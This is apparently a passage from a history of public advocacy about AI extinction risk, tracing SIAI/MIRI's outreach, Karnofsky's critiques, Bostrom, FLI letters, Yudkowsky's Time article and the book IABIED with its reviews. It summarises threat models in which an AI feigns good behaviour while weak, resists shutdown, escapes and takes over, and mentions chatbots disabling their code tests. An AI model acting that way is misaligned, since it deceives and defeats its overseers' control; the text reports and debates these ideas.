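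The strategy also assumed that people who reasoned well would end up agreeing with Yudkowsky about AI, but Hanson, who shared a blog with him, disagreed. In November and December 2008, the two argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts that MIRI later collected as a book. Hanson opened with companies that make tools for improving other tools. Such improvements can form a loop, in which each tool helps improve the next and the last helps improve the first. These loops exist throughout the economy, and Hanson doubted that one project could use them to overtake everyone else, because useful innovations are mostly small and spread between firms. Yudkowsky thought a machine that rewrote its own code was different enough to overtake everyone else. Neither persuaded the other, though both had spent years studying bias.

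### A short case for outsiders

SIAI also needed something a newcomer could finish in one sitting. The 2010 summary paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was far shorter than *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky and colleagues open by saying that they do not know when an intelligence explosion will happen. They also do not claim to predict whether it will go well, since trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. They say they are interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

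They start with motive, and argue that a machine merely indifferent to people would be dangerous. Such an AI would still have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because it could not reach its goal if someone destroyed it. So a wide range of designs could look safe in early tests and still be lethal once they became powerful enough.

They then describe two opposing pressures on the speed of progress. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first and later ones are harder to find. Overall, they expect rapid progress. If the obstacle to powerful AI is software, there may be plenty of cheap hardware to run many fast copies by the time someone writes it. They add that humans are probably nowhere near the limit of intelligence, being "the first and possibly dumbest species" able to build a technological civilisation.

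They concede that early researchers badly underestimated how hard AI would be, but reply that past failures do not guarantee future ones and that today's researchers have better algorithms, larger datasets and more research money. They think the stakes are high enough to justify preparing for AI to arrive in the medium term. They doubt that a treaty restricting AI would hold, because the benefits and competitive advantages are too tempting, so they propose making the AI itself benevolent.

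To show that this might be possible, they return to the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could have proved by inspecting it that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspector could have seen that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones. They hope designers could likewise guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even if they couldn't guarantee that it would succeed.

The paper is clear for its length, but several steps need more support. The argument about motive applies only to machines that pursue goals, and the paper gives little reason to think that advanced AI must do so. The argument about speed gives evidence for only one of the two pressures. Abundant hardware would let many copies of the first capable AI run, but it would not make later improvements easier to find. The Deep Blue example relies on a program whose purpose people can read in its code. Nobody can do this with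 today's most capable systems, because they learn their behaviour from data.

The paper also gives newcomers no estimate of how likely disaster is, and it does not explain how a program would come to control power supplies and robots, beyond supposing that it had access to them. Terms such as "utility functions" and "reflective equilibrium" suggest that the paper was meant for academics, as does the closing request for co-authors, visiting fellows and other collaborators. Readers who found the argument convincing but had no research skills would not have learned of any way to help.

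### Scientists who disagreed, and the comparison with religion

In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity, in which several prominent people rejected it. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to believe in it. He pointed out that people had once imagined domed cities and commuting by jet pack, and that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely. He also objected that raw processing power does not magically solve problems. This second objection counts against arguments from hardware trends, such as Kurzweil's, but has little force against SIAI's paper, in which Yudkowsky and colleagues say that AI is mainly a software problem and will need new insight. Readers who knew the subject only as "the Singularity" had no reason to notice the difference between Kurzweil's argument and SIAI's.

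John Horgan wrote in the same report that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how the brain produces a mind, and he called the Singularity a religious vision, not a scientific one. He repeated a joke by the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who called it "the rapture for nerds". The rapture is the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven. Believers in both expect a great event within their lifetimes, after which a superior being will end death and suffering or destroy everyone, and a small group says it knows how to prepare.

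The comparison does not show that the argument is wrong, because whether a machine can improve its own design does not depend on how the argument's supporters sound. The opening of the SIAI paper partly answers the charge, since it gives no date and promises no outcome. But the comparison did explain why an educated person might stop listening, as Muehlhauser accepted. He listed the resemblance to science fiction and apocalyptic religion among the difficulties of working on AI risk, along with a time horizon longer than most people care about.

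### GiveWell and the gap between concern and support

The most useful criticism came from Karnofsky, who believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. GiveWell's readers kept asking what it thought of SIAI, and he answered in a GiveWell post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He did not think that giving to SIAI was a good way to do good, but he planned to attend that year's Summit and learn more.

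In the comments, Karnofsky explained why he did not support the institute despite his concern. Many supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that paying seems justified however unlikely he is to be honest. Karnofsky would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but not because of a story that gave him no way to estimate the probability. He was also troubled that the case for existential risk charities would sound equally good "regardless of almost any empirical facts".

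Nick Beckstead replied with an analogy to voting, which can be reasonable even though a voter in an American swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would cut it by one in a billion on average. Beckstead thought it plausible, though he could not prove it, that a lifetime of well-chosen donations would cut the risk by more than that. He added that people who cannot name an exact probability can often still name a minimum. Karnofsky refused to name even a minimum for SIAI's chance of success. Although he and Beckstead agreed on the arithmetic, they disagreed about whether SIAI's arguments supported any initial estimate.

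When Karnofsky raised the matter in the 2011 interview, SIAI's staff agreed with him and said that others might invoke Pascal's Mugging on the institute's behalf, but "we don't". Yet Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he had met relied mainly on that argument. SIAI had attracted committed supporters and donors, but many of them defended its cause with an argument it rejected.

The interview notes also help explain why SIAI put so little work into convincing the public. Its yearly income was between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, so a few wealthy supporters could keep it running. Under "evangelism", staff spoke of getting more people interested and preparing for a team that would build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality for a wide readership, but nobody described a plan for a popular book about AI.

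### Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the replies

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections at length on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see them. He began by doubting that a machine designed to be Friendly would be safe. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the proof that its goals were good, he put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent once someone switched it on. The proof might contain a mistake or rest on the wrong definition of safety, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

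Karnofsky then proposed an alternative that he thought SIAI had ignored, which was to build software that works like Google Maps. It finds the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He called such software a "tool", and software that carries out the best action itself an "agent". He argued that a very intelligent tool would want nothing, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone, and that people could use it to study safety before they built anything riskier. He also argued that SIAI might be making disaster more likely by encouraging work on Friendly agents.

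His last main objection was that SIAI's forecast depended on too many specific things happening. He argued that specialised programs might gradually change the world so much that theories of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool makes it sound safer but doesn't make the mathematics much easier to get right. In a longer reply he imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer. People could not work out what the resulting protein would do, so they would have to trust the machine, and being able to refuse its advice would protect them very little. A systems administrator wrote in the same thread that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question, and once they did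 so reliably he let them act with as little human input as possible. He expected tools to turn into agents because that saves work, and companies have since built AI agents for much the same reason.

Karnofsky's remarks about communication were more damaging. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of SIAI's main goals, yet he had read a very large part of its public writing without finding a clear answer to any of his three objections. He also thought that such important claims, if argued well, should have won more impressive endorsements. SIAI's supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil as endorsers, but after watching them speak at the Summits, Karnofsky concluded that they probably disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil looked to transparency and strong institutions for safety. If Karnofsky was right, two of the most famous speakers at SIAI's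 conference were giving its audience views that differed from SIAI's.

He questioned the rationality strategy as well. He enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but saw no evidence that their author reasoned unusually well, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that the writer could play. He feared that SIAI's belief in its own superior rationality gave it an excuse to blame people's reasoning when they rejected its arguments, instead of improving its case. He also brought up a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

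Muehlhauser, SIAI's director, had read a draft. He generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or something that SIAI, then twelve years old, had not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". In his full reply he promised more papers and admitted that SIAI had not tried very hard to get endorsements, though he noted that the leading AI textbook now discussed Friendly AI over several pages. He explained that SIAI had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted, altruistic mathematicians. The Summit, LessWrong and the Harry Potter story, he said, were ways to find both.

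LessWrong readers praised Karnofsky's tone, and many welcomed the criticism. *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* impressed them less. One commenter called it a dry paper in answer to an intriguing short story, and complained that it kept referring readers to other documents, some not yet written. Another suggested that explaining more might lose support, because people may back a charity out of a general good feeling and each further detail gives them one more thing to disagree with.

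### Why SIAI dropped the word "Singularity"

By 2010 some of SIAI's supporters thought its name was putting people off. In a LessWrong discussion that year, one wrote that most people he had met elsewhere who knew of the institute, including some with science doctorates from leading universities, thought it was full of crazy people. Another was often embarrassed to give the institute's full name, or even to mention the Summit, because many people took the word "singularity" as a sign of a crank. A third reported that academics could not tell SIAI apart from Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded and that charged $25,000 for a two-month course. These anecdotes come from people already worried about the institute's image, but Yudkowsky had complained of the same confusion in 2007.

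That confusion also gave the institute its official reason for changing its name. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that the public would not mix up the two brands. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January and acknowledged that staff and supporters were fond of the old one. In its market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A vaguer name therefore suited the people it now wanted to attract, and MIRI called the vagueness "a feature, not a bug". A supporter wrote in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* that "Singularity" had pretty much lost its meaning and that the new name would not give newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

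The institute's work changed along with its name. It had already passed its rationality teaching to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and it now promised "a singular focus on research". MIRI (2013) explained that the design of its new website, which opened in February, reflected a move away from "movement-building". Timelines also dates the change to 2013 and describes it as less public outreach and more work on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

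## Books, open letters and films for a mass audience, 2014 to 2026

MIRI gave up most of its public outreach in 2013, shortly before other people brought the subject to a much larger audience. Until 2022 the best-known of them were a philosopher, a blogger and several eminent scientists, who asked mainly for research. In 2023 advocates began asking companies and governments to slow down or stop, and MIRI began arguing in public again, making one of the most drastic demands.

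### Asking for research, 2014 to 2022

Nick Bostrom, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press in 2014. Readers of Good and Yudkowsky already knew much of its argument, including the claim that a superintelligence with almost any goal could be dangerous to people. Bostrom wanted gifted mathematicians and philosophers to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone could build one. He did not call for abandoning the technology, because he thought a safe superintelligence could do enormous good. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that claims as important as SIAI's should have won more impressive endorsements. Similar claims now came from an Oxford professor, and Elon Musk recommended his book on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

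In January 2015 Tim Urban published two long essays, illustrated with stick figures, on his blog Wait But Why for people who did not read academic books. He began with Kurzweil's curves of accelerating progress, moved on to Bostrom's argument about control, and described a future that would end in either immortality or extinction. His readers therefore learned the forecasts that Yudkowsky had wanted to keep apart as a single story. His main example was Turry, a machine that a small company built to practise handwriting, which kills everyone so that it can keep writing notes. Urban asked his readers to do little more than think and talk about the subject.

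The same month, the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter on research priorities. Stephen Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many working AI researchers. The letter called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and suggested that AI might help end disease and poverty. Hawking had told the BBC a few weeks earlier that AI could end the human race, but the letter did not mention extinction. A researcher could therefore sign it without believing that superintelligence was near or even possible, so the list of names, though impressive, was weak evidence that the signatories shared Bostrom's worry.

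Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the fullest account by a working computer scientist in *Human Compatible* (2019). He blamed the danger on his field's definition of success, under which a machine is given a fixed objective and rewarded for achieving it. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Russell proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome. He presented the risk as an engineering fault that might be repairable, and asked other researchers to rebuild the foundations of their field.

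### Three demands in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months advocates could point to an AI system their audience had used. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI.

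The signatories asked whether people should automate all the jobs, let machines flood the news with propaganda, or develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also appealed to democracy, arguing that such decisions should not belong to "unelected tech leaders". The letter cited Bostrom's book and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of language models by researchers who then rejected the letter because they thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from those harms. The signatories ended by promising that humanity could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had.

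The institute soon had to explain, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect products already on sale. But the letter also called for new systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and it gave no reason to think that laboratories could meet that standard in six months.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected those who had signed and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, everywhere and indefinitely, and to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent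 large training runs. He made the appeal personal with a child called Nina, who might live if such a policy passed. He argued that politicians would act on this scale only if they realised that their own children would otherwise die.

His demand for airstrikes drew attention away from his reasons. Futurism reported that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. One reader there was pleased that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

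In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After this it was much harder to dismiss the fear of extinction as a view only outsiders held. But the statement named no policy, so company heads could sign it and continue to build more powerful systems.

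### MIRI's turn to public warning

MIRI had lost faith in its own research programme. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fool's Day 2022, arguing that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The announcement was presented as a joke but meant seriously. Stewart, a member of MIRI's communications staff, wrote in a newsletter that by 2024 the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time.

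MIRI published its communications strategy that May. It wanted to convince the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trusted, especially those with national security experience. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please their voters. As a less drastic first step, it asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls over computer chips that would let them halt AI development if they later decided to.

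Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, to be more diplomatic. She gave three reasons for refusing. Other organisations were already presenting a milder version of the message, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Audiences were tired of ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. The measures MIRI wanted were so large that only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade anyone to take them.

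In 1999 Yudkowsky had advised writers not to shock newcomers too much at once, and had hoped that politicians would leave the subject alone. MIRI was now telling newcomers the most shocking part first and asking them to vote with AI in mind. His old rule was that someone who later read everything should not feel deceived by the first article, which is easier to achieve when that article leaves out none of the shocking parts.

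MIRI found its blunt message hard to write. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes many false starts in explaining technical and upsetting ideas to people less technical than MIRI's usual readers. Senior staff knew from long experience how clever people misunderstood the argument, while new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. The team tried rapid message testing and long conversations with individuals, but these mostly produced hypotheses that still needed testing, so MIRI had committed to bluntness before it had good evidence of how the public would respond.

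### A forecast and a book, 2025

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story of the near future in which a fictional American company uses AI to speed up AI research while China races to catch up. In one ending the race continues and the machines kill everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control. The authors invited readers to argue with the forecast and write alternatives, but did not ask them to support a policy. Kokotajlo's credibility came from his work at OpenAI and from an earlier forecast that had turned out fairly well.

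*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out in September. MIRI called it its "major attempt" to warn policymakers and the public. Soares wrote in his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, that many people were alarmed about AI but afraid of sounding alarmist, and that the book should break this deadlock. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally, provided the builders use anything like current techniques.

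The book has three parts. The first explains why a superintelligence would be dangerous, the second tells a story in which one takes over, and the third proposes a treaty. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had helped write *AI 2027*, summarised the treaty's terms in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Leading countries would ban further progress in AI, inspect any large collection of the chips used to train it, and forbid research that makes training cheaper. As a last resort they would bomb data centres in countries that refused, even under threat of nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades. They ask people in power to signal that they are open to a treaty, and everyone else to spread the word, protest and vote.

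The book's *Media Kit* contains praise from an unusual range of people, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, the actor Stephen Fry and several former American security officials. Some recommended the book without accepting its conclusion. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, told readers they did not have to agree with its predictions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that the current course of AI would lead to extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. These endorsements are good evidence that respectable people will now discuss the subject, but weaker evidence that they accept the book's conclusion.

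### Paperclips and "grown, not crafted"

*Superintelligence* also changed how advocates explained the danger. It made famous an example that Bostrom had published in 2003, in which a factory gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine seeks more metal, energy and equipment, even beyond what people would willingly give it. It prevents them from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and eventually turns the Earth and everyone on it into raw material. Setting a limit may not help. Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep building equipment to check.

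The paperclip maker has no malice towards anyone, like the machine in *Creating Friendly AI* that consumes the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. The example makes that point quickly and memorably, but it also makes the danger look like the result of a badly worded order. A newcomer may reply that nobody would give such an order, or that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would know what the factory meant. Advocates answer that a machine can know what people meant without caring about it, but the story does not explain why the machine would fail to care. The story also assumes that engineers can give a machine exactly the goal they wrote down.

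Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they can. Yudkowsky had described current AIs in *Time* as "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", a passage Futurism quoted, and the book calls them "grown, not crafted". Programmers write a training procedure, not the rules that a modern AI follows. The procedure adjusts a vast quantity of numbers, a little at a time, until the system's answers score better. The finished system works, but nobody can read its goals in the numbers, whereas an inspector could have found the purpose of the chess computer Deep Blue in its code.

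Yudkowsky and Soares then compare AI training to evolution, which Alexander considers the book's central metaphor. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but it gave them hunger, lust and a desire for status instead of a single wish to reproduce. Those drives served reproduction well enough in the conditions where they evolved. People now use contraception, join monasteries and take drugs, and nobody could have predicted all this just from knowing what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to work similarly. If a company trains an AI to please its users, they think the AI will develop drives that resemble that aim only while it is weak.

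They illustrate this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep people talking. In the simplest version, it becomes superintelligent, puts humans in cages and forces them to chat with delight for ever. In the second, it prefers artificial conversation partners, as some people prefer cartoon characters to real lovers, so it kills the humans and builds its own. In the third, it finds that strings of nonsense please it more than conversation does. In the last, it likes angry partners, for reasons its makers could not have guessed. Mink's makers lose control of its goal during training, before anyone gives it an order, whereas the owners of the paperclip factory get what they literally asked for.

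This gives the newer explanation an advantage with people who use chatbots, because it starts from a fact about machines they know. But it takes a longer argument to get from that fact to extinction. If nobody knows what a superintelligence will want, it may well want something terrible, which is a strong reason for caution. To show that it certainly will, the book must also show that nearly every goal training might produce leaves no place for people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in a passage Collier quotes in *More Was Possible*, that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil strange purposes, so a machine is no more likely to create one by chance than humans are to build every house with a prime number of stones.

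Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, doubts that "grown, not crafted" adds anything to this argument. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he still expected programmers to craft AIs by hand. She also thinks the way AIs grow may weaken his case. They learn from human writing, and when they have harmed people, their motives have not been very alien. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people engaged and makes money. The book uses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an example of an AI growing into an alien shape. Collier replies that acting like a jealous lover is hardly alien, and that developers have since made such open hostility very rare.

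Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He said Yudkowsky had never been optimistic about hand-written values, because nobody knew how to write the right ones or design a process that would find them. He thought the book discussed current systems partly because the public knows them and partly because they show how little researchers understand. He denied that developers had solved alignment even for today's chatbots, which have praised Hitler, encouraged delusions and disabled the tests meant to check their code. These examples show that control is still poor, but Harms agrees with Collier that the core of the argument does not depend on any particular kind of AI. A reader who remembers only the phrase has therefore learned why engineers lack control, but not why that must be fatal.

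### How reviewers received the book

The book was an immediate bestseller, but MIRI (2025) acknowledged that journalists were often polarised, some calling it essential and others dismissing it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) complained of "third-rate sci-fi" and bad geopolitics. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but was "a chore to read". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* set style aside, arguing that the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is true. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, recommended the book in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* and described his own full review as very positive.

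Readers who took the risk seriously were among the most disappointed. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes hoping that the book would explain in detail how modern AI works and why the eminent researchers who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were worried. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* largely accepts that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques, but objects that the book often drops that condition. From the other side, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of a company that works on automating jobs, called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom, but complained that it lacked the evidence its title had led them to expect.

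Collier worries about superintelligence, but she thinks the book leaves out a premise it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. She argues that this is true only if AI jumps rapidly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes. The book mentions an intelligence explosion in only two sentences of its introduction and does not defend the idea. She recommends that newcomers read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which at least contain the full argument.

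Yudkowsky had seen an earlier version of the review and told her that his arguments did not depend on a sudden jump. Harms developed this reply, noting that Sable, the AI in the book's story, cannot improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity. He said Yudkowsky and Soares designed the plot to show that an intelligence explosion is unnecessary. He compared the problem to an asteroid heading for Earth. Earlier spaceflight helps, but there is only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because failure kills everybody. Experience with weak AIs also helps, but it doesn't give anyone practice with a machine that can take over the world.

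Collier admitted in the comments that she had been careless in using the most extreme version of the idea, but she kept a narrower objection. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think overnight with a new technique, and by morning it has a workable escape plan, which still looked to her like a sharp break with earlier systems. Another commenter replied that Sable only had more of the abilities that existing models already show. Collier also doubted that intelligence alone was enough to take over the world. Biologists had told her that engineering diseases as the book imagines would need many slow experiments. Her main complaint was that the book promised to show that everyone would definitely die. She would have accepted a book that said the chance of this was unacceptably high.

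Collier's argument is stronger on this point. The asteroid comparison shows that the last attempt matters enormously, but how likely that attempt is to fail depends on how much earlier practice carries over, which neither the comparison nor the story can settle. Collier herself says that her objection leaves most of the case for caution intact.

Alexander would recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction, but he disliked the story for similar reasons. Sable escapes through a consumer product, steals cryptocurrency, and releases a virus that gives people cancer, so that they hand over huge amounts of computing power in return for cures. Each twist gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing sounds crazy. In *AI 2027*, which he had worked on, companies release a misaligned AI for the usual commercial reasons and gradually let it run the economy.

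### Blunt or moderate messages

Alexander had once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of organisations with more prestigious staff or Geoffrey Hinton as a spokesman, and it answered "moral clarity". He describes two camps. Moderates like himself think there is perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, and they want to make companies more open, support the more responsible ones and study how AIs form goals. MIRI seems to put the chance at around 95 to 99 per cent and considers those measures hopelessly weak. Each camp says what it believes, and each also thinks its own message is more persuasive. Moderates expect caution to keep governments and industry listening, while MIRI expects the public to respond to plain speaking.

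Soares argued for plain speech in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so people who sound ashamed of their fears teach others to find those fears shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest said only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everybody out, perhaps starting within three years.

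Soares's other evidence came from requests for endorsements. Of about seven national security professionals MIRI approached, five praised the book strongly, Shanahan gave his qualified statement and one had no time. But most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and few of the celebrities Soares wrote to without an introduction replied. He says that these results are partly filtered. The endorsers had also agreed to look at a whole book, which most voters will never do.

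Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. Its drafters ignored Soares's advice to state the danger of extinction openly, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped to draft it, thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought mildness had made the bill suspicious, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He recognised that the veto did not show which of them was right, since each could explain it. The endorsements later surprised the friend, who still did not conclude that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

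The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gives a contrary anecdote in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He recalls trying to persuade a rich man who took the risk very seriously to start donating to AI safety. The man could have doubled charitable spending in the field, but the conversation failed because he equated AI safety with stopping AI, which he considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that the *Time* article was largely to blame. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent and favours pursuing many partial measures at once, including ways to slow AI down. He fears that people who hear that only a worldwide ban can save them will give up, because they do not expect one.

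Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications team, replied that MacAskill already agreed with much of what mattered to MIRI, such as monitoring chips and keeping the option of a halt. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered that MIRI had chosen to build its book around the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, which he and MacAskill rejected, when weaker claims would justify most of the same policies. He thought it was reasonable for critics to discuss the claim on the cover.

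All these stories come from people already committed to one side, and none compares how the same audience responds to both messages. The two camps also differ in what they believe, not just in how forcefully they say it. A campaigner who thinks the chance of disaster is 10 per cent cannot honestly adopt MIRI's message, even if tests show that it works better. She can still follow Soares's advice to state her own view without embarrassment. He says that courage applies to the content of a message, and that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

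### Wider coalitions and calls from the laboratories

The Future of Life Institute moved closer to MIRI's demand in October 2025, when it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. By the institute's own summary, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had instead asked for a pause with a fixed minimum length. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, so neither political party could easily claim the cause. Requiring public buy-in gives the public something close to a veto, which Hibbard would have welcomed in 2003.

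The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, presents a choice between replacing people in more and more roles while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions, and building AI that strengthens communities. People who have never thought about superintelligence can support the declaration because they worry about work or powerful companies.

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) covered both hopes and fears about AI. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father, and he asked pessimists, optimists and the heads of AI companies what kind of world his child would live in. Yudkowsky had also written about a child's future in *Time*, to argue for a shutdown, while Roher used his child's future to ask the questions a confused viewer might have. He coined "apocaloptimist" for someone who takes the danger seriously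 but refuses to despair. The film encourages viewers to get involved but doesn't ask them to support a treaty like MIRI's.

Some of the people building the most powerful systems have also asked for limits on their own industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a United States Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for less in a *New York Times* article in June 2025. He wanted a national standard requiring developers to publish how they test their most powerful models and guard against serious risks. Unlike MIRI, he did not ask companies to stop building them. Either man would be hard to accuse of not understanding the technology, though both have a commercial interest in how any rule treats their competitors.

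### What became of the promised benefits

SIAI's 2004 press release promised help with disease and poverty. MIRI still believes in benefits of this kind, but its 2024 strategy says only in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human machines would be tragic. The supplement to the 2025 book, which Harms quotes, makes a smaller promise that under a ban people could keep the AI tools they have and developers could still build narrow, supervised AI for medicine. Like the Future of Life Institute's "AI summer", this is meant to reassure people that they could stop the race without losing much.

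The grander promises now come mainly from AI companies. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggested that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He argues for both the benefits of AI and caution about it, much as SIAI did in its early years, but he also runs a company that sells AI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and expected it to bring great gains in science and living standards. MIRI had dropped the word "Singularity" from its own name in 2013 because it put researchers off.

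## How far the messages travelled

The books, letters and films of the past decade reached many more people than SIAI's essays and conferences had. Newspaper archives, search records, bestseller lists and YouTube's viewing figures give a rough idea of how many more. Most of these sources measure attention to AI in general rather than to the claim that it might escape control or kill everyone.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

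For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and tick any hopes or fears from a fixed list that it expressed.

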